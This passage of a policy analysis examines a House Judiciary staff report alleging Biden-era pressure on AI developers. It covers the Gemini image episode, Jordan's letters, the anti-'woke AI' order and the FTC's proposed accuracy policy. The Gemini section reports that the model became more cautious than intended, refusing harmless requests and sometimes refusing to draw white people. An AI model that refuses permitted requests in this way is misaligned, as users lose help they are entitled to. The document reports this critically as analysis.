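The table compares the commitments with the NRA's allegations, using the considerations from *Vullo*.

| Consideration | Vullo and Lloyd's, as the NRA alleged | The White House and AI developers |
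|---|---|---|
| Authority | Vullo could investigate insurers, bring civil charges and agree fines | The White House could not fine a company for breaking a commitment, but had influence across the government |
| Request | Stop insuring gun groups | Test models, share information, label AI content, study and reduce bias |
| Consequences | Leniency over unrelated violations if Lloyd's agreed | "Every lever", with none specified |
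| Reaction | Lloyd's agreed and told its underwriters to drop the NRA | Sixteen companies signed; the staff produced no message showing that any did so out of fear |

Zients's remark is reasonable evidence of pressure to keep the commitments. It is much weaker evidence of pressure to suppress speech, because most of what he wanted to enforce had little to do with speech. This assessment would change considerably if a private message showed an official linking a company's answers on some topic to a regulatory decision.

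### Google's Gemini images

The staff offer one case study of a model going wrong, Google's Gemini chatbot, which gained image generation in February 2024. Users who asked for a German soldier from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founders produced similar anachronisms, and Gemini sometimes refused to draw white people at all. On 22 February, about three weeks after launch, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

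Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained the next day that the company had made two mistakes. It had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because it has users all over the world, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan did not mention the government. Google had reasons not to blame the White House, so his account does not rule out government pressure, but it fully explains what users saw.

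The staff say only that federal pressure "may have caused" the problem, and they cite press stories and a letter from Jordan himself. Neither is independent evidence of what happened inside Google.

The staff had a better source in the committee's interview with a Google employee on 11 April 2024. The employee said that external testing was the only White House commitment Google had not already been meeting. This supports the staff a little, since it suggests that the commitments changed what Google did in one respect. But it weakens their account of Gemini, because if Google was already working on bias before it signed, the commitments are a poor explanation for that work. Google had published a principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias in 2018, when Trump was president. The Supreme Court found the same problem with claims about Facebook, which had tightened its COVID-19 rules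 before the White House contacted it.

External testing is also an unlikely cause of these images. Outside testers might have encouraged Google to show more diverse people, but they might equally have prompted the model for a Viking or a pope and noticed the problem before the public did. To connect the White House to the faulty images, the staff would need to show that engineers changed the tuning after an official or a tester made a request, and the interview does not show this.

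The most relevant federal guidance, NIST's examples of biased image generators, can't have contributed to the episode because NIST published it five months later, in July 2024. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110 came earlier and may have reinforced a view that Google already held. If "may have caused" means only this, it is defensible, but the same could be said of almost any influence on the company, including its customers and its own staff.

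The Gemini pictures were a fiasco about race and history. For evidence of political bias, the staff relied on Lukianoff, who had found that ChatGPT did not treat all requests for poems praising politicians alike. His test was sensible, because if only the name in the request changes, a different response suggests that the model treats the names differently. But chatbots can answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next, and companies update them often, so a convincing test would need many politicians from each party and repeated attempts. Even a clear result would not show whether the bias came from the training data, the people who rated the model's answers, a rule about public figures, or something else. None of these would implicate the White House unless someone could show that it had asked for them.

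### Alphabet's letter of September 2025

In September 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded to Jordan's subpoenas with a statement. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) reproduces the main passages. Alphabet wrote that senior Biden officials had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" and pressed it about COVID-19 content that did not violate its policies. It said the administration had created a political atmosphere meant to influence platforms, and it called any government's attempts to dictate its moderation "unacceptable and wrong".

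These statements support the staff's account of social media, especially since Alphabet said officials kept pressing for the removal of posts that broke none of its rules. However, the pressure it described concerned users' posts and videos. The passages do not mention Gemini, training data or the voluntary commitments, so they do not directly support the staff's case about AI.

Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, reaches the opposite conclusion from Jordan. He emphasises Alphabet's statement that it "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently", which he takes to mean that the company listened to officials and turned them down. He thinks this makes it less likely that officials threatened the company. He is right that the statement undermines any claim that the White House controlled YouTube's decisions. But a company can resist a real threat, and under *Vullo* its reaction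 is only one consideration.

Masnick also points out that Alphabet was writing to Jordan, the chairman who had subpoenaed it, and that its letter promised to let some banned YouTube accounts return. Jordan wanted those accounts back. If companies tell powerful officials what the officials want to hear, as the staff argue happened under Biden, there is reason to be cautious about what Alphabet told Jordan.

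## How the report was received, and what became of its proposals

The report attracted little attention in December 2024. Hoodline's *House Judiciary Alarms Ring Over AI and Free Speech* (2024), an AI-assisted article, summarised it the day after its release. Reclaim the Net, a site that campaigns against online censorship, was more enthusiastic. Its article, which Todayville also carried, suggested that governments exaggerate the danger of AI disinformation because they want to use AI for censorship. Democrats, former Biden officials and AI researchers do not seem to have published any reply.

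"Censorship's Next Frontier" came out at a poor time, a day after a bipartisan House task force published its own AI report, with 253 pages and 89 recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses to the task force's report. Two days after "Censorship's Next Frontier" appeared, Jordan's subcommittee released its very long final report. The lack of replies to "Censorship's Next Frontier" may therefore show only that few people read it.

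Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming has made the most use of the report since its release. In June 2026 she introduced a bill on AI censorship, and in a July article she quoted the staff's claim that AI companies "raced to comply with the government's directives". Her office wrote in *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026) that the report "found" the Biden administration was coercing developers to suppress content, which is too strong because the staff only inferred the coercion.

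### Jordan's letters to the AI companies

On 13 March 2025, Jordan sought direct evidence by writing to the sixteen AI companies that had signed the voluntary commitments. His letters cited the report in their first footnote and asked for five years of records about the Biden administration's influence on the companies' models. He did not write to Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the commitments.

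The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* lists the letters as requests, though Engadget called them subpoenas. A company can be held in contempt of Congress for defying a subpoena, but it risks little more than a later subpoena if it ignores a letter. Jordan knew the difference, since he had subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier about the Biden administration and censorship.

By mid-August 2026, seventeen months later, the committee had not published a report on the AI companies' replies, though its *Reports* listed new work on censorship by advertisers, the European Union and Brazil. The absence of a report is weak evidence against the staff's theory, because the committee had been quick to publish embarrassing emails from Facebook and Amazon and would probably have publicised a similar email to OpenAI. But the companies may have sent very little, and the committee may have been busy with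 other things.

Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI, xAI and eight other companies in March 2026. Those subpoenas, like the ones he sent to eight technology companies in February 2025, concern pressure from foreign governments. A February 2026 staff report on the European Commission drew on documents from this inquiry. The House Judiciary Committee's announcement of that report, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), describes more than 100 closed-door meetings at which European officials pressed social media platforms to change their rules. The foreign inquiry does not help establish what Biden officials said to AI developers.

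### The two bills and their successors

The staff proposed that federal officials have no say over the lawful outputs of private AI models and not make funding depend on them. They also proposed that the government stop paying for research on content moderation or bias, not work with foreign governments to regulate lawful speech, and avoid European-style AI regulation. The staff backed two existing bills, neither of which was written with AI in mind.

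Dan Bishop's Censorship Accountability Act (H.R. 4848) would have let people sue federal employees, except the president and vice president, for violating their First Amendment rights. People can already sue state and local officials for this under a Reconstruction-era law, but the Supreme Court has never allowed a suit for damages against a federal official over free speech.

As in *Murthy*, a chatbot user would still have had to trace whatever the model left out to a particular official. The House Judiciary Committee also acknowledged, in a footnote to its report on the bill, *Censorship Accountability Act* (2024), that qualified immunity might protect officials. That defence later ended the NRA's suit against Vullo.

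Jordan's Free Speech Protection Act (H.R. 4791) would have banned federal employees and contractors from directing online platforms to censor protected speech. His bill and Bishop's both died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, sixteen days after the report came out. Plural Policy's *Censorship Accountability Act* (2023) records no floor vote on Bishop's bill, and LegiScan's *Free Speech Protection Act* (2023) shows that Jordan's never left its first subcommittee. Members have since introduced several similar bills.

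| Bill | Sponsor and date | Aim | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4848 | Bishop, July 2023 | Let people sue federal employees over free speech | Judiciary Committee approved it 19–11; expired |
| H.R. 4791 | Jordan, July 2023 | Ban officials from directing platforms to censor | Stayed in subcommittee; expired |
| H.R. 162 | Hageman, January 2025 | Let people sue federal employees over free speech | Sent to House Judiciary Committee |
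| S. 188 | Rand Paul, January 2025 | Senate version of the Free Speech Protection Act | Sent to Senate Homeland Security Committee |
| H.R. 9279 | Hageman, June 2026 | Let people sue federal employees over AI censorship | Sent to House Judiciary Committee |
| S. 4749 | Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, June 2026 | Curb official pressure over online speech | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee |

The Cruz–Wyden bill, known as the JAWBONE Act, has a Democratic sponsor, Wyden. Hageman's AI bill is the closest to what the staff wanted. According to her office, it would cover any federal employee who tries to "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI provider to alter its model's outputs or training data based on viewpoint. This goes well beyond *Vullo*, which lets officials encourage a company as long as they don't threaten it.

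### Research, foreign partners and European-style rules

The Trump administration has done much of what the staff asked for in these three areas, mainly through orders and agency decisions that a later president could reverse. None of Trump's AI orders cites the report, and some of the changes were already Republican policy when the staff published it. The party's July 2024 platform, for example, promised to repeal Executive Order 14110.

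The National Science Foundation announced in April 2025 that it would stop funding anti-misinformation research that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, and it cancelled existing awards. It based the decision on an executive order about free speech that Trump had signed on his first day in office.

Federal research on AI bias has continued, but with a different target. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. This is worth studying, and Americans who use Chinese models might want to know the results. But the staff's proposal, taken literally, would rule it out, because it is government research on political bias in AI.

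The administration has also been less cooperative with foreign partners. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States declined to sign an international declaration on AI, and Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to resist burdensome foreign rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sounded much like the House staff when he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But most of the institute's technical work has continued. The renamed center still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for risks related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

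Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports on the largest models. With no comparable federal law, the closest equivalent to European regulation was in the states. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of high-risk AI, in areas such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

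In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Governor Jared Polis already had reservations when he signed the Colorado law, and legislators postponed it months before Trump's order. In 2026 they repealed it and passed a revised act. The order may have added to the pressure on them, but the House report probably didn't cause the repeal.

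Congress has been slower to act. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would create a federal standard and block state limits on AI development for three years (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

### The order against "woke AI"

The report's main proposal was that the government should not interfere with the output of private AI models. In March 2026 the White House endorsed a similar position in its *National Policy Framework*, which asked Congress to stop agencies from coercing AI providers into changing content for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress. But the administration had already begun using federal contracts to influence models' answers.

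In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms, the company may have to pay to remove the model.

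Trump gave one of the same examples as the staff, complaining about an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. He also named ideas he did not want developers to build into models, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism.

The government's defence is that it is acting as a customer. Trump wrote in the order that officials should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, but should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. The defence has some force, because if the Army buys a chatbot to summarise maintenance reports, it can reasonably specify how the chatbot should behave. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups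 that generally oppose government control of speech, conceded that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order unconstitutional and urged AI companies to resist it. He argued that it gives them a strong financial incentive to keep their chatbots from upsetting the Trump administration. A developer might sell everyone the same model rather than maintain a separate one for the government, so the terms of a federal contract could change what the public sees.

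Markey's reasoning is very close to Jordan's. Both think a company that depends on the government will adjust its speech to please officials, even if it could legally refuse. Markey's argument was easier to make because the order spelled out the link to money, whereas the staff had to infer what companies feared from Biden's guidance. The order may still be lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with a proposal that federal funding should not depend on a model's lawful outputs.

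Hageman's office cites the order in support of her bill. But the bill would let people sue when an official encourages a vendor to alter a model's outputs based on ideology, and telling a vendor to remove "woke" ideas from a model would seem to qualify. The office's summary does not mention an exception for federal purchasing.

Some Republicans would go further than purchasing. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Blackburn of Tennessee promoted a draft bill that would "ensure that AI platforms promote viewpoint diversity". She presents this as the opposite of censorship, but a government that can decide whether a chatbot offers enough viewpoints has a say over lawful outputs.

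### The Federal Trade Commission and accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy that could affect models sold to anyone. Trump had asked for it in Executive Order 14365. The FTC approved the proposal 2–0 and invited comments until 31 July.

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In earlier AI cases it mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The proposed statement extends deception to the design of the model. The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to give them the most accurate or useful answer it can, so a developer that secretly steers the system towards some other goal may be deceiving them.

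The FTC does not treat hallucinations as deceptive in themselves, and does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. A company might also avoid trouble by telling users what its model is designed to do, according to the FTC's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

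The best part of the FTC's defence is that a developer could keep its preferred values as long as it was honest about them. The theory also makes good sense in some cases. If a shopping assistant claimed to recommend the best laptop but secretly favoured whichever manufacturer paid the most, few people would object to the FTC stepping in. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, likewise treated the integrity of AI as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), pointing out that people now use these systems for financial, legal and medical questions.

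But the FTC's own examples are more political. It warns about developers who train a model to correct what they see as "historical injustices" in the facts, or who suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'". It also argues that complying with a state law, such as Colorado's revised act, is no excuse.

The FTC's proposed policy statement is meant to undermine state AI laws such as Colorado's. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes its argument as conflict pre-emption, the principle that a state law gives way when it conflicts with federal law. If Colorado required a company to steer its model and the FTC Act forbade the steering, the company could not obey both. However, the FTC's allowance for disclosure weakens this argument, because a company that could follow Colorado's law and tell its users about it would face no conflict.

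Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Their technical objection is that there is no neutral, unaltered model for a developer to return to. A newly trained language model predicts likely text and is not much use as an assistant. Developers then train it further, often by asking people which answers they prefer, and this always involves choices about what a good answer is. Accuracy is easy to define for software that diagnoses a disease, because its results can be checked against known cases. It is much less clear what it would mean for a chatbot as a whole to be accurate, though some of its claims may be plainly false.

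Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object on constitutional grounds that the FTC would be judging which views distort the truth. They compare the policy to requiring newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer whenever officials think ideology has made the reporting less accurate. They add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's output on vaccines or climate science. This should worry the House staff as much as anyone, since much of the social media pressure they had objected to concerned vaccines.

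The groups also say that the statement's vagueness invites jawboning. A developer cannot easily tell how much steering is too much, so its safest course is to find out what the commissioners want. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the FTC should return to its core work of protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the FTC did not identify any consumer deceived by this kind of steering. The free-market R Street Institute also filed comments, *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026).

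The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, objects for a different reason. Its *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of wrongly assuming that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Reducing bias can have that effect, as it did when Gemini drew historically inaccurate images of soldiers. But if a speech recognition system makes more mistakes with one accent than another, correcting the bias makes it more accurate.

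The FTC's statement was still a proposal in early August 2026, when Noble and Tsukayama were urging the agency to withdraw it. Even a final version would be guidance rather than a rule, so a company could ignore it without breaking any new law. NIST's guidance was voluntary too, and that did not reassure the staff, even though NIST had no power to punish anyone, whereas the FTC can investigate AI companies and take them to court.
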